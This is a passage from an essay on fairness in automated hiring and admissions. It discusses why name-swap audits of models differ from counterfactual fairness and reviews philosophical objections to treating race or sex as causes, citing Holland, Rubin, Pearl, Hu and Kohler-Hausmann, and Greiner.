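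The measured gap also depends on the task. Suppose a model in effect scores applicants out of 100, and a Black name adds one point. If the cutoff is 50 and 4% of applicants fall less than a point short of it, the name test finds a gap of four percentage points in pass rates. If the cutoff is so low that almost everyone passes, the test finds almost no gap. If an employer instead asks the model to rank two applicants with identical résumés, it ranks the one with the Black name first every time. The bias is one point in all three cases. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tests for bias in the wording of the résumé summaries that models write, using 320 first names from eight groups defined by race and sex.

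A model that shows no gap when names are swapped may still take race into account. The pain-management review also describes research in which nine open models could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés with the names removed, and swapping the name doesn't change that prose.

### Why a name swap does not test counterfactual fairness

Researchers often call the résumé with the swapped name a counterfactual, which invites confusion with counterfactual fairness. Suppose that past discrimination has cost Black applicants two years of relevant experience on average. With $A = 1$ for Black applicants, $X$ for years of experience and $U$ for everything else that affects it,

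$$X = 6 - 2A + U$$

A Black applicant has four years of experience, so $U = 0$. One employer calls back anyone with at least five years. A second employer uses the same cutoff but first adds two years to every Black applicant's experience.

| | Actual application | Name changed only | Race changed with all its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| First employer calls back | No | No | Yes |
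| Second employer calls back | Yes | No | Yes |

The first employer passes the name test but fails counterfactual fairness, and the second does the reverse. As in the red-car example, the name test in effect compares the applicant with a different person, here a less promising white applicant with $U = -2$. That comparison is right if the aim is to bar only the direct path, but not if the aim is also to undo what earlier employers did.

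### Whether race and sex can be causes

The last column of the table concerns what would have happened to this applicant as a white person with a different career. Some statisticians doubt that this question has an answer. Paul Holland and Donald Rubin coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". On this view, the effect of a treatment on a patient is the difference between the patient's health with it and without it. Both must be possible for the same patient, even if we see only one. A drug meets this condition, but it is hard to say what treatment could give the same person another race. Holland therefore limited causes to "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". Pearl and others reply that something can be a cause even if nobody could change it, as long as we can say what would follow if it changed.

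Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection than the difficulty of changing anyone's sex. They challenge modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism, which could change while every other arrow and the meaning of every variable stayed the same. Without modularity, we can't switch off some paths and leave others running.

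They begin with religion. Imagine a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and to believe in the resurrection. Modularity would then allow every Catholic to start going to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, without changing what "Catholic" means. That is absurd because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. The relation is constitutive, just as hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule rather than an earlier cause of it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but the religion could not drop it and remain the same religion.

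Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex is similar. They argue that being a woman in a society like ours partly consists in others treating you as suited to some subjects and not others. In their words, "Math is a male-y thing". If so, choice of department helps make up the social category of sex. The Berkeley graph is then wrong to draw an arrow from sex to department choice, because the arrow treats sex as a separate bodily trait that causes the choice.

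Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the division between direct and indirect effects has little moral or metaphysical justification. They compare sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is being irrational and unkind. But this isn't the kind of discrimination that worries us about sex, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. They would acquire one if schools steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers paid them less. So, on this view, the patterns that a causal graph labels as indirect effects make the direct effect a serious wrong.

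I find it useful to separate large hypothetical changes from small ones here.

We calculate the indirect effect in the Berkeley case by supposing that women apply to each department in the same proportions as men. Engineering might then no longer count as a male subject, and its committee might behave differently, so there is little reason to assume that the old admission rates would still apply. One woman ticking a different box on the form would have no such effect. The objection also confuses two issues. The social background may explain why it is wrong to react to an applicant's sex, but we can measure whether a committee reacts to it without removing that background.

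### Studying perceptions instead

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, answer the manipulation problem by studying the effect of the race that a decision-maker perceives, which an experimenter can change by changing the name on an application. This approach is consistent with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which Rubin helped to coin.

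Defining the treatment as the employer's perception of race also settles when it happens. It begins when the employer first learns or guesses the applicant's race, after the applicant's schooling and work history. If race instead acts from birth, almost everything on a résumé comes after it, and holding those things fixed removes part of the effect. In *Causation and Manipulation, V* (2006), Greiner warns that the perception approach works only for a specific decision-maker, such as a jury or a company facing a lawsuit. It does not work for "the public" or for all American employers at once, so it cannot estimate the effect of gender on pay across the country.

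Defining race as perceived race greatly limits path-specific fairness. Perceived race does not affect the applicant's schooling, address or past jobs, so the paths through them disappear from the graph. Only the direct path and any paths through the decision-maker's own judgements, such as Harvard's personal rating, remain.

In their 2024 article, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that even this path is less clear than it looks, because perceiving someone's race includes beliefs about how people of that race live. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two people, one Black and one white, were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the white person's presence there surprising and the Black person's unremarkable, so making the location the same makes the cases differ in another way. Researchers therefore cannot hold "everything but race" equal,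 and they have to make a moral choice about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment.

If beliefs about poverty are part of perceiving someone as Black, then names that prompt those beliefs do not contaminate the experiment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who mention both employer experiments, accept the conclusions people have drawn from much of this research, but add that those conclusions need a moral premise. Here the premise is that applicants with equal résumés deserve equal treatment whatever else their names suggest. Most people would grant that for a sales job, but it is easier to dispute for the prosecutor, who might reasonably think a clean record means more for someone the police stop more often.

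### Race as shorthand

Kusner and colleagues instead treat a change of race in a causal model as a "notational shortcut" for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. Randomising the names on applications changes one of these, the employer's perception of the applicant's race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, similarly propose dividing race into elements and studying their effects separately.

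In the example of the two employers, the lost two years of experience might be shorthand for earlier employers throwing away applications because of the name. Those employers could have acted otherwise, so it makes sense to ask what experience the applicant would have had if they had kept the applications. This reply works best when the specific changes are spelled out. It helps less with counterfactual fairness, which needs all the changes at once, including ones nobody has listed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would also ask whether each component of the trait keeps its meaning when separated from the others.

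### What survives the objection

If the objection is right, path-specific fairness still works where the path starts from something more specific than race or sex, such as the name on an application. It also works for the pigment that absorbs an oximeter's light, because the absorption is a physical mechanism whatever race is. Suk and Lyu's algebra question qualifies too, because a teacher can change a student's vocabulary without changing the student's ethnicity.

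Some of the other calculations are still useful as arithmetic. Anyone checking how Berkeley's committees behaved can compare the number of women admitted with the number expected at the rates for men, even if the difference is not the effect of sex "on its own". The corrected records for the Adult income data are less useful, because they depend on estimating what a woman's marital status would have been if she were a man.

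We can also keep the sorting of paths by treating it as a list of the facts that a decision-maker may rely on. For example, the list might let a committee consider which department someone applied to, and let a bank consider income but not zip code. Each entry would need its own moral defence, and it would not be enough to call a path indirect.
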